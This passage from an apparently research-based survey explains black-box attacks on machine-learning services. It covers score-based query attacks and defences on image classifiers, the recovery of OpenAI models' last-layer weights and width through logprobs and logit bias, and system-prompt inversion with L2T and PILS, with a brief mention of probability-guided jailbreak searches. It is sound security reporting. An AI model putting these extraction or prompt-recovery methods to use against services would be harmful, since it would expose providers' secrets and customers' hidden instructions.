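Adversarial training reduces the number of small changes that fool the model, while AAA leaves all of them in place and makes them harder to find with the scores. Chen and colleagues accept that AAA doesn't help against someone who has the model itself or who uses an adversarial example made on another model. They also tested QueryNet, an attack that trains surrogate models on the service's replies and uses them to guide its search. It reduced the AAA model's accuracy to 49.63 per cent after 2,500 queries, compared with 80.59 per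 cent for the Square attack.

### Reversing direction after a stall

An attacker who knows about the linear version can exploit it by keeping the changes that raise the reported margin. When Chen and colleagues tried this, accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.36 to 57.31 per cent. They designed the sine version in response, and the same trick lowered its accuracy only from 78.34 to 76.41 per cent. They concluded that the sine version could withstand attackers who adapt.

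In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) found a simple way around the sine version too. Their attacker first tries to lower the reported margin. After 23 failures in a row, the attacker switches to trying to raise it, and after another 23 failures switches back.

The sine column of the table shows why this works. Because the curve is smooth, a stretch that misleads an attacker searching in one direction helps an attacker searching in the other. As the true margin falls from 5.9 to about 4.3, the reported margin falls to about 0.2, where the ordinary attack gets stuck. An attacker who then searches for higher reported margins can bring the true margin down to about 1.7, where the reported margin peaks at 5.8. When the attacker switches back to searching for lower ones, both margins fall to zero.

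Fu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the undefended networks had labelled correctly, with 2,500 queries per picture and a limit of about 13 brightness steps. On the RegNet-Y network, AAA-sine's accuracy fell from 61.7 per cent under the ordinary Square attack to 41.5 per cent under the reversing attack. The linear version's accuracy fell from 79.9 to 17.5 per cent. Results on two other networks followed the same pattern.

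Dashtbani and colleagues came up with almost the same attack and called it Pendulum. Against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10, it raised the Square attack's success rate from 45.8 to 81.4 per cent. But AAA still raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 115 to 2,946. The two sets of results suggest that Chen and colleagues missed the problem because they ran their adaptive tests for only 100 queries, too few for an attacker who waits for 23 failures before each switch to make many switches.

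### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues' own defence removes the smooth stretches. It again divides the margin into intervals of length τ, but each interval has two lines, one rising and one falling. If *b* is the bottom of the interval and *h* a constant between 0 and 1, the lines are

$$l_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(l-b), \qquad l_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - h(l-b)$$

The upper and lower lines together look like a "less than" sign across the interval. The service divides the interval into narrow strips and alternates between the two lines from one strip to the next, which gives the defence its name. It changes only the top class's score, and the label stays the same.

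In their main tests, Fu and colleagues used τ = 6, *h* = 0.3 and 50 strips per interval. Some nearby margins then come out like this:

| True margin | Line | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | upper | 5.23 |
| 4.7 | lower | 0.39 |
| 4.6 | upper | 5.02 |
| 4.5 | lower | 0.45 |
| 4.4 | upper | 4.88 |

An attacker at a margin of 4.9 accepts a change to 4.7, because the reported margin drops to 0.39. After that, every smaller margin in the interval is reported as a higher value, so the attacker is stuck. Reversing direction doesn't help much. The attacker would accept 4.6, which is reported as 5.02, but would then reject 4.4 and accept a move back to 4.9.

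Fu and colleagues tried four versions of the Square attack: the ordinary one, the reversing one, one that accepts a bad change half the time, and simulated annealing, which accepts bad changes often at first and less often later. The table gives each defence's accuracy (%) under the version that reduced it most. The noise figures are for the stronger of two settings.

| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
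|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| Random input noise | 53.1 | 53.8 | 73.0 |
| AAA, linear | 22.2 | 17.5 | 40.6 |
| AAA, sine | 36.8 | 41.5 | 56.3 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 60.9 | 66.3 | 81.4 |

None of the four versions averages repeated replies, so the tests understate how vulnerable the noise defence is. The Dashed Line Defense still performed clearly better. Simulated annealing did the most damage to it, and that attack makes little use of the scores at first. Its opening settings accept even a change that raises the reported margin by 6 about 79 per cent of the time. It left RegNet-Y with 61.5 per cent accuracy when there was no defence, close to the 66.3 per cent it left with the defence. In these tests, then, the distorted scores helped the attacker little more than trying changes almost at random.

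Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the ordinary attack can succeed against a version of the defence that chooses between the lines at random. If each line is equally likely, the picture starts with a margin of at least 6, and no single change can move the margin by as much as 0.5, the attacker succeeds at most once in 2,048 attempts, even with unlimited queries. Real attacks don't always meet these conditions, and the ordinary Square attack fooled RegNet-Y on about 24 per cent of pictures. Fu and colleagues don't recommend the random version, because an attacker could repeat a query until both lines had shown up, which takes three queries on average if the lines are equally likely.

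A more serious problem with the fixed version is that an attacker who knows τ and *h* can recover the true margin from a single reply. With these settings, the lower line always produces values in the bottom 1.8 of an interval and the upper line always produces values above that, so the attacker can tell which line the service used and reverse its formula. A reported margin of 0.39 must come from the lower line, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.39)/0.3 = 4.7. The attacker doesn't need to know where the strips are. Fu and colleagues tested attackers who change how they search, but not one who reverses the formula. Their results hold only as long as the settings stay secret, or at least hard to work out from the replies.

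The harm to customers is also unclear, since Fu and colleagues give no calibration figures. With two plausible classes, true margins of 4.9 and 4.7 both correspond to a confidence of about 0.99. The service would report 0.995 for the first and 0.60 for the second, so two nearly identical pictures could fall on opposite sides of a customer's threshold.

### Gradient Confusion Defense

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) propose the Gradient Confusion Defense in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. AAA and the Dashed Line Defense use only the margin, while this defence also uses how each logit responds to each pixel. The service can calculate this because it has the model.

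Let *f* be the true margin in probabilities and *f̃* the margin in the probabilities *ỹ* that the service returns. The service looks for the *ỹ* that solves

$$\min_{\tilde y}\; \langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde f(x) \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat y - \tilde y\|_1 \le \xi$$

where *ŷ* is the honest output. The angle brackets measure how well two directions agree. The service therefore tries to make the direction that an attacker would infer from the scores point as far as possible from the true one. Javeri and colleagues set the limit ξ on the total change to 0.5. They solve a simplified form of the problem numerically, and on ImageNet they optimise only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time. If the winning label changes, the service restores it.

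They also prove that if the angle between the true and the inferred direction is θ, an attacker making very small random changes misjudges at least θ/180° of them, which is 28 per cent at 50 degrees. Over 100 steps of the Square attack on ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the average angle with this defence stayed at around 25 to 28 degrees, compared with 8 to 10 degrees for AAA. Any angle below 90 degrees still leads the attacker downhill, so at these angles the defence slows the search but does not reverse it.

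The Square attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 model on 99.4 per cent of pictures when allowed 1,000 queries per picture and changes of up to about 13 brightness steps. AAA-sine cut this to 43.4 per cent, and the Gradient Confusion Defense cut it to 30.7 per cent. The Gradient Confusion Defense's advantage was less consistent on ImageNet. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the attack succeeded on 33.8 per cent of pictures against the Gradient Confusion Defense and 26.7 per cent against AAA.

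Javeri and colleagues then ran two adaptive attacks on the transformer, averaging ten replies and reversing direction after ten failures:

| Defence | Averaging | Reversing |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, sine | 21.9% success | 40.5% success |
| Random logit scaling | 36.2% success | 23.6% success |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | 24.0% success | 30.1% success |

Judged by each defence's worst result in the table, the new defence is the best of the three. But both adaptive attacks did worse against it than the ordinary Square attack's 33.8 per cent, so they are little evidence of how it would hold up against a determined attacker. Averaging can't help against a defence that always gives the same reply, and Dashtbani and colleagues designed the reversing attack for AAA. The query budget was also small, since the reversing attack needed well over 2,000 queries on average in their tests. Nobody has yet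 published an attack designed for this defence.

It also disrupts customers' results more than the other four defences that Javeri and colleagues measured on ImageNet. The total change to the probabilities averaged 0.58, which means that 29 per cent of the probability moved from some classes to others. The average can exceed the limit of 0.5 because the service rescales the probabilities afterwards. The average was 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. The extra calculations add about 15 per cent to the time each prediction takes.

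### Attackers who need only the label

AAA, random logit scaling, the Dashed Line Defense and the Gradient Confusion Defense always or almost always leave the winning label unchanged, so an attack that uses only the label works about as well with them as without them. Fu and colleagues say that their defence neither helps nor harms against such attacks.

As with ADS-C and MemGuard, an attacker can ignore the scores, but here that takes many more queries. At Amazon's 2016 rate, a Square attack of 100 queries would cost one cent, and a label-only attack of 5,000 queries would cost 50 cents. Both amounts are small, but thousands of near-identical pictures from one account are much easier to notice than a hundred. Misleading scores therefore help a service more if it watches for such patterns.

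To hinder label-only attacks as well, a defence has to change some labels. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add noise to the model's hidden layers, and they find in their analysis that this helps against both kinds of attack. Honest customers also get some wrong labels. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, this defence reduced accuracy by between 0.2 and 3 percentage points, depending on the network.

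Attackers have also used language models' token probabilities to guide searches for prompts that get past the models' refusals. They have also succeeded with other methods against models that return no probabilities.

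## Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's language models

Tramèr and colleagues could calculate the weights of Amazon's classifiers because a logistic regression has one layer and the attacker chooses its input. A large language model has dozens of layers, and its users can neither see nor choose the input to the last one. But in 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered that last layer using only the log probabilities and logit bias that OpenAI offered to ordinary customers. The queries for two older models, ada and babbage, cost less than $20 in total.

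Carlini and colleagues found the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial services. They had a working version in November, and in December they told every company they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI gave them permission to attack its models and confirmed their results, and the researchers then deleted the data. They published in March 2024, after Google and OpenAI had changed their services.

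### Why the logits reveal the model's width

With *h* for the hidden state and *W* for the last layer's matrix of weights, the logits are

$$z = Wh$$

The number of entries in *h* is the model's width. *W* has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. In LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits.

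Take a model with four tokens and a width of two. Let the rows of *W* be (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (1, −1) for D. Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

An attacker who sees only the logits can notice that the third list is the first minus the second. The logits for any other prompt will also be a combination of the first two lists, because every hidden state is a combination of (3, 1) and (1, 2). Only two of the lists are independent, however many prompts the attacker sends, so the width must be two.

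Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that breaks a table of numbers into separate patterns and gives each pattern a strength, called its singular value. The singular values of the table above are 6.71, 3.87 and 0. If a rounding error changed the third prompt's logit for A from 2 to 2.01, the last singular value would be about 0.005, which is still about 800 times smaller than the second. The attacker sorts the singular values from largest to smallest, finds where they fall by the largest factor, and counts the values before that drop.

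Carlini and colleagues checked the method on open models whose widths they knew. For Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the drop appeared after slightly more than 2,048 prompts and did not move when they sent more. The estimate was off by at most one for five of the six models they tried. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768. At its usual numerical precision, that model uses only 757 independent directions, so the attack found its effective width.

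### Recovering the matrix

The same lists of logits also reveal *W*, apart from an unknown linear transformation. In the example, the attacker can use the first two lists as the columns of a new matrix. Its rows are (3, 1) for A, (1, 2) for B, (4, 3) for C and (2, −1) for D. With a hidden state of (1, −1), this matrix gives 2, −1, 1 and 3, the correct logits for the third prompt. The original model gets the same logits from a hidden state of (2, −1).

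Every row of the attacker's matrix is the true row multiplied by the same 2 × 2 matrix *G*:

$$\tilde W = WG, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker doesn't know *G* and can't work it out from these logits, because replacing *W* with *WG* and the hidden state *h* with *G*⁻¹*h* leaves them unchanged. Carlini and colleagues prove that no attack of this kind can recover *W* exactly, because there is always another model that has a different last layer, and earlier layers adjusted to compensate, but gives the same output for every prompt.

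For a real model, the attacker takes the new matrix from the singular value decomposition, which uses more prompts than the minimum and so reduces numerical error. On the six open models, Carlini and colleagues found the *G* that best matched each recovered matrix to the true one, then measured the remaining error. It ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006 per weight, compared with 0.02 for a matrix of random starting weights.

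### Turning five logprobs into a full set of logits

OpenAI returned only the logprobs of the five most likely tokens, so the attackers used the logit bias to bring the others into view.

Let *R* be the most likely token for a prompt and *i* some other token. The attacker adds a bias *B* to the logit of *i*, large enough to bring it into the top five. The service then returns these logprobs for the two tokens:

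$$y_i = z_i + B - L, \qquad y_R = z_R - L$$

*L* is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias. The attacker doesn't know *L*, but it is the same in both equations, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

In the example, the first prompt gives logits of 3, 1, 4 and 2, so C is the reference token. Suppose the service shows only the top two logprobs. The attacker adds 10 to the logit of B, and the service returns −0.001 for B and −7.001 for C. The formula gives −7.001 + 0.001 + 10 = 3, which is the original logit of C minus that of B.

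With five logprobs per reply, the attacker can compare four tokens with the reference at a time, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. These queries give every logit for the prompt, up to a constant shared by the whole list. The attacker can make lists from different prompts comparable by subtracting each list's average from its entries. The average is a fixed combination of the numbers in the hidden state, so subtracting it adds no new patterns to the table.

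Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries by giving one token a very large bias, so that the model wrote it repeatedly. They gave four other tokens a slightly smaller bias, which kept them in the top five without being chosen. Because OpenAI reported logprobs for every token the model wrote, a ten-token reply gave four logits for each of ten prompts: the original, the original plus one copy of the repeated token, and so on.

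An attacker who wants only the width can collect logits for just part of the vocabulary. The number of tokens and the number of prompts each need to be only slightly larger than the width.

### What less generous interfaces reveal

Carlini and colleagues also worked out attacks for services that return less than OpenAI did. If a service returns only the top token's logprob and allows only a bias of 0 or −1, an attacker can lower another token's logit by 1, which raises the top token's logprob by an amount that depends on the other token's probability. In the example, lowering B's logit in the first prompt raises C's logprob from −0.4402 to −0.4197, so the attacker can calculate that B's probability was 0.032. The method is imprecise for rare tokens, because lowering the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million would raise the top token's logprob by only about 0.0000006.

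If the service returns only text, the attacker can still recover logits by binary search with the logit bias. Searching one token at a time is slow, so Carlini and colleagues biased many tokens together. When the model outputs one of them, its biased logit must be at least as high as each of the others, so a single reply limits the possible values of many logits. Their best version chooses biases that give each token a similar chance of being output, which makes the reply harder to predict and therefore more informative.

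The table shows how precisely each method recovered the logits in their tests and how many queries it used per logit. Each additional bit of precision halves the error.

| Service returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top five logprobs | Solving for all five at once | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top logprob only | Bias of 0 or −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
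| Text only | One token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Text only | Many tokens at a time | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Text only | Many tokens, balanced biases | 18.0 | 3.7 |

Solving for all five tokens without a reference token gives five logits per reply instead of four, so it should need the fewest queries. However, it involves subtracting nearly equal numbers, which magnifies small errors, so the attackers sometimes have to repeat queries with a different bias.

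The best text-only method needs close to the minimum number of queries. A reply that can be any of 300 tokens carries at most about eight bits of information. Carlini and colleagues use this bound and some simplifying assumptions to calculate that an ideal attack would need only about one fewer query per logit.

### What the attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five models that OpenAI was offering on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five recovered widths were exactly right, but asked them not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models.

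| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the full last-layer weight matrix only for ada and babbage. After alignment with the true matrices, the errors were below 0.0007. For the other models, the paper estimated the cost of recovering the weights but did not extract them, to keep them secure. The $2,000 estimate usually quoted for gpt-3.5-turbo applies to the instruct version, and the estimate for the chat version was $8,000.

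The logprobs also revealed that ada and babbage use LayerNorm in the layer before *W*. LayerNorm, which many language models use, shifts the hidden state so that its entries average zero. This removes one dimension, but a constant that the model adds afterwards normally restores it. An attacker can cancel the constant by subtracting the average logits over all prompts from each prompt's logits. If the apparent width then falls by one, as it did for ada and babbage, the model uses LayerNorm.

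An attacker who learns the width gets a clue to the model's total size, which companies often keep secret. The matrix can't generate text on its own, because an attacker without the earlier layers has no hidden states to put into it. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. They presented the attack mainly as evidence that someone could take exact weights from a large commercial model.

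### An independent estimate, and a test for changed models

Finlayson and colleagues independently found much the same method and tried it on a version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of logits and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but they guessed that the model's true width was 4,096. They argued that widths are usually powers of two and that faulty replies can only make a model look wider. About 500 faulty lists among the 6,000 would explain the difference.

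The guess of 4,096 is reasonable but uncertain. One of the three widths that Carlini and colleagues published, babbage-002's 1,536, isn't a power of two, and the range that Finlayson and colleagues measured includes another round number, 4,608, which is nine times 512. Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size. This inference depends on the width being 4,096.

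If both guesses are right, the last layer would have 4,096 weights for each of 100,000 tokens, or about 410 million in all. An attacker who recovered it would have only about 6 per cent of the model's 7 billion parameters.

OpenAI could return slightly different logprobs for the same query, perhaps because it ran copies of the model on different hardware, and this complicated the attack. Finlayson and colleagues dealt with it by leaving the two most likely tokens without a bias. The gap between those two tokens' logprobs doesn't depend on the biases given to other tokens, but it differed slightly between variants of the output, so they could use it to tell which variant each reply came from. This method needs more queries. If there were four variants, a full list of logits would take about 133,000 queries instead of 25,000.

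Once an attacker has as many independent lists as the model's width, they need only some of the logits for each new prompt and can calculate the rest. In the example, suppose a new prompt has logits of 2 for A and −1 for B. The only combination of the first two lists that fits is the first minus the second, so C must be 1 and D must be 3. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the attacker needs about 4,096 logits from each new prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses the same fact to shorten a model's output without losing information, as a step towards recovering hidden prompts.

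Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in what customers could do with the method. Each model's possible lists of logits form a different space, which can serve as the model's signature. In the example, C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, so a list of 3, 1, 5 and 2 must have come from a different model. They tested this on copies of Pythia-70M saved at different points in its training. Output from one copy fitted only that copy's space, not even those of the copies saved just before and after it.

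Customers can therefore use the method to look for changes that a company hasn't announced:

| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same space | No change |
| Different logits, same space | New hidden prompt, or retraining of earlier layers only |
| Different logits, slightly different space | A small update to the last layer |
| Different logits, different space | Retraining of the whole model |

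The third and least developed case is LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute and makes a simple change to each matrix of weights. Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient way of detecting it to future work. The test can also show that a company is secretly selling access to someone else's open model, although the company could escape detection by retraining the model slightly.

Because of these uses, Finlayson and colleagues suggested that companies treat the leak as a feature. They argued that knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor build a better one, and that customers would trust a service more if they could check for unannounced changes.

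### What OpenAI and Google changed

Removing the logit bias stops both teams' attacks, but customers lose the setting's ordinary uses. Carlini and colleagues note that Anthropic's service was never vulnerable, because it didn't offer a logit bias.

Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing the bias with a list of tokens that the model must not write, and say that this would still prevent their attack. That is true only if blocking a token does not change the returned logprobs. If it does, blocking a token is a more extreme version of giving it a bias of −1. In the example, blocking B would raise C's logprob from −0.4402 to −0.4076, and the attacker could calculate B's probability as before.

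OpenAI and Google kept both features but stopped customers from using them together. OpenAI changed its service so that a bias no longer affected the top logprobs it returned. Customers could still steer the model's text with a bias or see its unaltered logprobs, but they could no longer use a bias to reveal more logprobs. An attacker then has to use one of the text-only methods. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs ten times as much when bias and logprobs don't work together. The change would therefore raise the estimated cost for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from $2,000 to around $20,000, which might deter a researcher but is unlikely to deter a rival company.

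Finlayson and colleagues point out another weakness in relying on cost. Once someone has paid for the first few thousand full lists of logits and made them public, anyone can reuse them. Each new list then takes about 24 times fewer queries for a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

Limits on the number of queries are hard to design. A service could stop customers from learning too many logits for any one prompt, since the attack needs at least as many as the model's width. But a limit set just below the width would reveal the width. The service would also have to track prompts across all customers, because an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, and this record would create privacy risks.

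Adding noise to the logits makes the drop in the singular values harder to see and puts errors into the recovered matrix. Carlini and colleagues tried noise that stays the same each time a prompt is repeated, so an attacker can't average it away by repeating the prompt. They measured the errors this noise caused in the matrix, but not how much worse it made the service for customers. A small amount of noise is probably not enough. Storing weights in fewer bits, as companies often do to save memory, introduces similar small errors, and the attack found the width of LLaMA-7B just as easily with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit ones.

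A more targeted defence makes the model look wider than it is. The service adds extra columns to *W* and fills the matching entries of the hidden state with random numbers. The new columns are too small to affect the text noticeably but large enough to show up among the singular values. Carlini and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

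The paper doesn't test the false dimensions against an attacker who expects them. If the service draws new random numbers for each reply, two full lists of logits for the same prompt will differ only in the false dimensions, which would help an attacker separate them from the real ones. Fixing the random numbers for each prompt would avoid this. The attacker's matrix would still contain the true one, mixed with the added columns, so the defence hides the model's width better than its weights.

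The most thorough solution is to change the model's architecture. The attack works only because the vocabulary is larger than the width. Models that write text one byte at a time choose among about 256 possibilities, far below the width of a large model, so their logits can vary freely. Another option is to split the last layer in two, with a nonlinear function between the halves and a middle stage larger than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second half alone would have more than 10 billion weights. Either change requires training a new model, which is a lot of work if the only goal is to hide the width.

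### Attempts to go further since 2024

The method doesn't extend to the second-last layer, because the nonlinear functions inside a language model break the simple relation between hidden state and output. Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025), in *Clone What You Can't Steal*, try to get round this by recovering the last layer, keeping it fixed, and training a copy of the other layers by distillation. They report that a six-layer copy reproduced 97.6 per cent of the geometry of the original's hidden states, and conclude that an attacker could copy a production-grade model this way.

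The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. It copied only distilGPT-2, which has 81 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model would be about 86 times as large. It also assumed a service that returns unrounded logits for more tokens than the model's width in every reply, whereas OpenAI returned five logprobs.

The original model also performed very badly in their tests. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 1,826 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. This is equivalent to choosing at random among 1,826 equally likely tokens, whereas a working language model usually scores in the tens on such text. The copy's perplexity was 1,959, about 7 per cent higher, but this is weak evidence of how well the method would copy a model that worked. Gharami and colleagues also report no comparison with a copy trained by distillation alone, so it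 isn't clear that recovering the last layer helped.

Other researchers have tried to learn more about *W* itself. Most language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, which puts all hidden states on a sphere. Multiplying by *W* stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. An attacker who collects enough logits to work out the ellipsoid's shape can narrow the unknown transformation *G* down to a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Carlini and colleagues showed that this works on a model with 14 million parameters.

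Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, improved the calculation and tested it on a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. The recovered values closely matched the true ones, but the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width. A model with a width of 4,096 would therefore take about 69 billion times as long. The attacker would also need around 8.4 million lists of logits, instead of slightly more than 4,096.

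Finlayson and colleagues suggest using this difficulty to verify which model produced an output. An attacker who has recovered the space of possible logits can forge the simpler signature by inventing lists of logits that lie in that space. But nobody yet knows how to produce new points on a large model's ellipsoid without having the model or working out the ellipsoid first. A company could give the ellipsoid's parameters to a trusted auditor, who could then check whether a set of logprobs came from the company's model without seeing the prompt or the rest of the weights.

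A blog post called *precision extraction* describes a much smaller leak, the number format that a service uses for its logits. Some services use BF16, a 16-bit format with only 65,536 possible values. The attacker takes 20 logprobs from one reply and tries every BF16 value as the logit behind the first. Each guess fixes the constant difference between logits and logprobs, and therefore the other 19 logits. If some guess makes all 19 valid BF16 numbers, the service almost certainly uses BF16. The results suggest that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. Adding a little random noise to the logprobs defeats the method.

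The 2024 attacks needed a logit bias, which many services have since stopped offering. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the width without one. They assume the service returns only the logprob of the token the model has just written. To collect logprobs for many tokens, they send the same prompt repeatedly at a temperature of 2 and record each token and its logprob. Their prompts are unlikely mixtures of characters, such as emoji, Braille and Arabic letters, because these make the model spread its probability over many tokens. Once enough tokens have appeared at least once for enough prompts, they have a complete table of logprobs and can estimate the width from the drop in its singular values.

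On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23 per cent on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10 per cent for twelve. For a model with a width of 4,096, the average error would give an estimate of about 3,150 or 5,040. Ellis and colleagues also estimate the number of layers and parameters from the time the service takes to produce its first token. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average error of these estimates is about 53 per cent.

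The attack needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At $1 per million tokens, its rough estimate of the width would cost over $200,000, whereas Carlini and colleagues found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for $200 in January 2024.

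## Recovering hidden prompts from next-token probabilities

Many companies place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before a customer's text. The model reads the hidden and visible text together, so its next-token probabilities depend on both. In language model inversion, an attacker uses the model's outputs to recover a prompt they can't see. The attacker wants one particular text, whereas inverting a face classifier produces a typical picture of a class.

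*Language Model Inversion* tested how far into a passage a word still affects next-token probabilities by replacing one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym and comparing the probabilities with those for the original passage. Further along the passage, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions could fall almost to zero because the likely tokens had nearly the same probabilities. But many digits of the individual probabilities still differed, and much of the information about the replaced word was in the probabilities of tokens the model would hardly ever choose.

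### Reading one set of probabilities

The first attack of this kind, from 2023, trains a second language model, called an inverter, to guess the prompt. The attacker starts with about 2.3 million known prompts and records, for each one, the probabilities that the target model gives to all 32,000 tokens that could come next. The target was Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and the inverter was T5, an older and much smaller model that turns one text into another. T5 represents each token as 768 numbers, so the attacker cuts the 32,000 log probabilities into 42 pieces, passes each piece through a small network and gives T5 the results as if they were tokens.

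This method, later known as logit-to-text or L2T, exactly recovered 26.6 per cent of the test prompts given to the base version of Llama 2, which continues a text. It exactly recovered 23.4 per cent of those given to the chat version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Many of the other guesses had the right form but the wrong details. For example, the method reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize as one about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

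### Compressing the probabilities and reading more of them

In 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* introduced PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), a method for recovering hidden prompts from the probabilities at many steps of a model's reply. Llama 2 produces more than a million probabilities over 32 steps, so PILS first compresses the list from each step.

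The compression relies on the same fact as the attacks on OpenAI's last layer, that the hidden state *h* determines all the logits. If *w*ᵢ is the last layer's row of weights for token *i*, and *r* is a reference token, then

$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r)\cdot h$$

Each difference between two tokens' log-probabilities gives a linear equation in the hidden state. If the model's width is *D*, then *D* independent differences contain the same information as the full list of probabilities. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights, because the inverter can learn to recover the prompt directly from the differences.

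The four-token model from the previous section has a width of two, and its first prompt gave logits of 3, 1, 4 and 2 for A, B, C and D. With D as the reference, the differences for A, B and C are 1, −1 and 2. C's difference is twice A's for every prompt, so the attacker can drop C without losing information. Dropping B instead would lose information, because C's difference adds nothing to A's. To avoid such choices, PILS randomly picks 100 more tokens than the model's width.

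For GPT-3.5 Turbo, L2T would need all 100,277 logprobs from one step. PILS would need about 4,600 per step if Finlayson and colleagues' measurement of the model's width is right, so it could use 21 steps with fewer logprobs than L2T needs for one. The compression doesn't seem to lose useful information. With only one step, PILS recovered 27.0 per cent of the prompts given to the base model, about the same as L2T.

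Extra generation steps help because the start of a reply may reveal little about the request. Llama 2 Chat often opens with "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" and only later repeats or paraphrases details of the prompt. In one example, the inverter couldn't recover the word "afraid" until the model had written "fear". It recovered "felt" after the model wrote "have", so the word that helps isn't always similar to the one recovered.

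For Llama 2 Chat, exact recovery rose from 24.3 per cent with one step to 40.5 per cent with 16 and 47.0 per cent with 32. An inverter trained on 32 steps reached 51.1 per cent when given 64.

### How often PILS recovered the whole prompt

The comparison below includes two methods that don't use probabilities. Output2prompt, which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov published in 2024, trains T5 on the text of the target model's replies. The other method asks the model to reveal its prompt, using whichever of 20 requests worked best. The figures are percentages of prompts recovered exactly. The held-out prompts resemble the training prompts. Of the other two sets, one contains programming requests and the other contains conversations written to test whether a model is helpful and harmless.

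| Target | Method | Held-out prompts | Code | Helpful and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Asking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | L2T, best version | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Output2prompt | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat | PILS, 64 steps | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama 2 base | Asking | 36.5 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Llama 2 base | L2T | 26.6 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| Llama 2 base | PILS, 32 steps | 51.2 | 48.1 | 35.4 |
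| Llama 3 Instruct | PILS, 32 steps | 32.6 | 21.6 | 5.1 |

PILS more than doubled the best earlier result on held-out prompts for Llama 2 Chat and more than tripled the best earlier result on code. The earlier result on code came from output2prompt, which uses the text of replies, so the text of a whole reply can reveal more about a prompt than the probabilities at a single step.

Asking the base model for its prompt beat PILS on two of the three sets. Base models tend to repeat earlier text word for word, so an attacker may not need probabilities. The table slightly overstates how well asking works, because the testers chose the best of 20 requests after seeing the results. The average request recovered only 5 to 14 per cent of prompts, but an attacker could find a good one by trying all 20 on prompts of their own. Asking never recovered an exact prompt from the chat model, which the testers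 had also told to keep its prompt secret.

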